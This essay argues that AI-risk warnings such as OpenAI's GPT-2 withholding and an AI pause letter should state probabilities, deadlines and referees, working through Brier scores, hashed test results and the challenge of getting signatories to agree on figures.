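| **Deadline** | Twelve months after publication | 22 March 2028 |
| **Probability** | 20% | 10% without a pause, 8% with one |
| **Who settles it** | Three outside researchers, named in advance, who can see what websites have removed | A panel of insurers and security researchers, named in the letter |
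| **What ends the precaution** | Another group publishes an equally good model, or readers find the full model's text no more convincing than the smallest model's. | Two outside auditors find that a new model obeys its restrictions in at least 999 of 1,000 trials, or twelve months pass. |

In the GPT-2 version, the test period starts when OpenAI publishes the model, so it would have run from November 2019 to November 2020. If the forecast had covered only a release in February 2019, OpenAI would have made it untestable by withholding the model.

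OpenAI would also have had to end the delay about three months sooner, when the Brown students published their copy in August 2019.

The table compares the forecast's Brier score with that of a hypothetical critic who put the chance of such a campaign at 2%. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if there is no such campaign | Score if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
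| Critic, 2% | 0.0004 | 0.9604 |

As far as anyone knows, there was no such campaign in those twelve months, so the critic would have won by about 0.04. If there had been one, OpenAI would have won by about 0.32, eight times as much. Over many similar warnings, the 20% forecast would score better if harm followed more than 11% of them, the midpoint of the two forecasts. Either result would have given the public one entry in a record of such forecasts, which doesn't exist today.

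The deadline in the rewritten pause letter would not have passed yet, but readers could have used the letter at once. Its two probabilities, 10% without the pause and 8% with it, imply that the pause would remove only a fifth of the risk. If the disaster did exactly $1 billion of damage, that reduction would save $20 million on average, and a six-month delay would very probably have cost the labs more. To justify the pause, the Institute would have had to name a larger disaster or explain why the pause would remove more of the risk, and either would have given critics a specific claim to dispute.

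Nobody could test both probabilities, because the labs would either pause or not. The Institute could have addressed this by adding a smaller forecast, such as that auditors would finish testing a first model within six months of a pause starting. If the labs had paused and the auditors had achieved nothing by September, the pause would have looked like a poor precaution whatever happened to AI later.

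### What precision costs

A company often can't publish the test results behind its warning, because some would help attackers, as Anthropic's would have, and others would reveal how a rival's product works. Readers must take an unpublished result largely on trust, however exact it is. But OpenAI could have published a hash of GPT-6.1 Astra's scores and pass mark in September and revealed both after releasing the next model. That would have shown that it hadn't changed the pass mark in between. OpenAI could also have let the AI Security Institute confirm the result without publishing the details. A hash can't show that the company ran the tests honestly, so outside access is the better safeguard where a company will allow it.

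A precise test can also measure capability when the question is how much harm will follow. Mythos Preview wrote 181 exploits for Firefox, but that doesn't show how many criminals would have used it, or how many of their targets would have been protected in other ways. Companies may be tempted to report only the capability because it is much easier to measure than harm. They could publish the capability finding on the first day and add a separate forecast of harm with its own probability and deadline. If the capability is real and no harm follows, people learn that attackers didn't want it, couldn't get it or were stopped, and they can lower the next forecast of harm without doubting the next capability test.

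Giving a number can also create false confidence. A reader who sees "20%" may think OpenAI calculated it, when it would have been a guess. Anthropic's 89% was measured, but a careless reader could still apply it to thousands of flaws that no contractor had looked at. Authors can reduce the problem by giving a range and explaining where it came from. If OpenAI had written "somewhere between 5% and 40%, mostly from our own judgement", nobody would have mistaken this for a measurement. A critic could still have scored both ends, which come to 0.0025 and 0.16 if nothing happens. Vague words leave readers to guess a number themselves, and readers of "could" in 2019 seem to have guessed a high one.

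The most practical objection is that people who sign an open letter may not agree on a probability. Tens of thousands of people could sign the pause letter because they had to agree on a demand but not on a probability. Moshe Vardi, who signed despite rejecting nearly every line, and James Koppel, who feared extinction, would never have accepted the same figure. If the Institute had insisted on one, the letter might have received only a few hundred signatures and much less attention.

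But signatories can publish their own estimates without agreeing on one. The Institute could have asked each person for the chance of a defined disaster by a fixed date, with and without the pause, and printed the spread of answers below the names. Newspapers would probably have quoted the most frightening answer and opponents the lowest. Even so, readers would have learned in March 2023 that many who signed did not expect a catastrophe, which Struckman and Kupiec found out only through interviews. The 2025 statement shows that a large coalition can also agree on when a precaution should end, and it could agree on a pass mark in the same way. Some people would refuse to sign because of the pass mark, and the Institute would have to decide whether a testable demand was worth losing them.
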